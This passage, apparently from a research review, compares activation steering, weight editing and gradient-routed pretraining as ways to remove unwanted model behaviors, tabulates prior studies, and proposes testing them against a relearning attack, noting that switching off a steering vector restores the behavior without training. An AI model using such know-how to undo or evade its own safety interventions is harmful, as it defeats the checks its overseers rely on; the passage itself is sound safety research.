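*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* identifies a more general difference. A block turns x into x + F(x), where F is its MLP. Changing the MLP's output weights rescales F(x) but leaves x unchanged, while steering after the block acts on the sum. Suppose x is a single number and F(x) is max(0, x). The inputs 2, 1 and −1 then give 4, 2 and −1. Reversing the sign of the MLP's output weight changes these results to 0, 0 and −1. Steering that multiplies the sum by one fixed number and adds another can't make the same change, because it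 can turn both 4 and 2 into 0 only by turning every result into 0.

In practice the difference was small on the tasks the researchers chose. Trained steering of this kind came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. Training weights and steering together did up to 3.8% better than either alone, provided the two were forced to learn different directions. These experiments tested how well the methods learn new tasks, so they don't show whether steering and fine-tuning would be equally good at removing a behavior.

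Intervening on activations, weights or gradients therefore doesn't always affect the model's computation in three different ways. The interventions still differ in who can undo them, even when a steering vector and merged LoRA weights have the same effect on the answers.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests interventions on activations, weights and gradients against the same relearning attack.

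| Study | Activations | Weights | Controlled gradients | Reduces a behavior | Relearning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, AxBench | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues, RePS | Yes | Yes | No | With vectors only | No |
| Si and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Reasoning length only | No |
| Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
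| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Glass and colleagues did fine-tune their models after editing them, but they used ordinary data and tested only one kind of edit. Experiments on GRAFT, which controls gradients, compared it with preventative steering but measured cheating, not relearning. Experiments on SGTM and DETER, which also control gradients, included relearning attacks and compared each method with RMU. However, the two teams applied RMU to such different models that their RMU results can't be used to compare SGTM with DETER.

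A direct test would use the same model design and unwanted behavior for every method. Researchers would train three models from scratch: an ordinary model, an oracle trained on filtered data and a gradient-routed model. They would then steer one copy of the ordinary model, edit a second and apply unlearning to a third, tuning each intervention until all three reduced performance on general text by the same amount. They would measure how many tokens of fine-tuning it took to restore the behavior in each model. They would test the steered copy twice, once with the vector switched on, as it would be if the attacker used a fine-tuning service, and once with it off, as it could be if the attacker had the weights. With the vector off, the behavior would return without any training.

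The choice of behavior also makes comparison difficult. Steering studies mostly target tendencies such as refusing or lying, while pretraining studies target knowledge of subjects such as biology. Dang and colleagues' steering vectors changed tendencies but didn't make a model selectively forget hazardous knowledge, so a test on knowledge would probably put steering at a disadvantage. A test on lying would disadvantage gradient routing in pretraining just as much, because that method needs labeled text.
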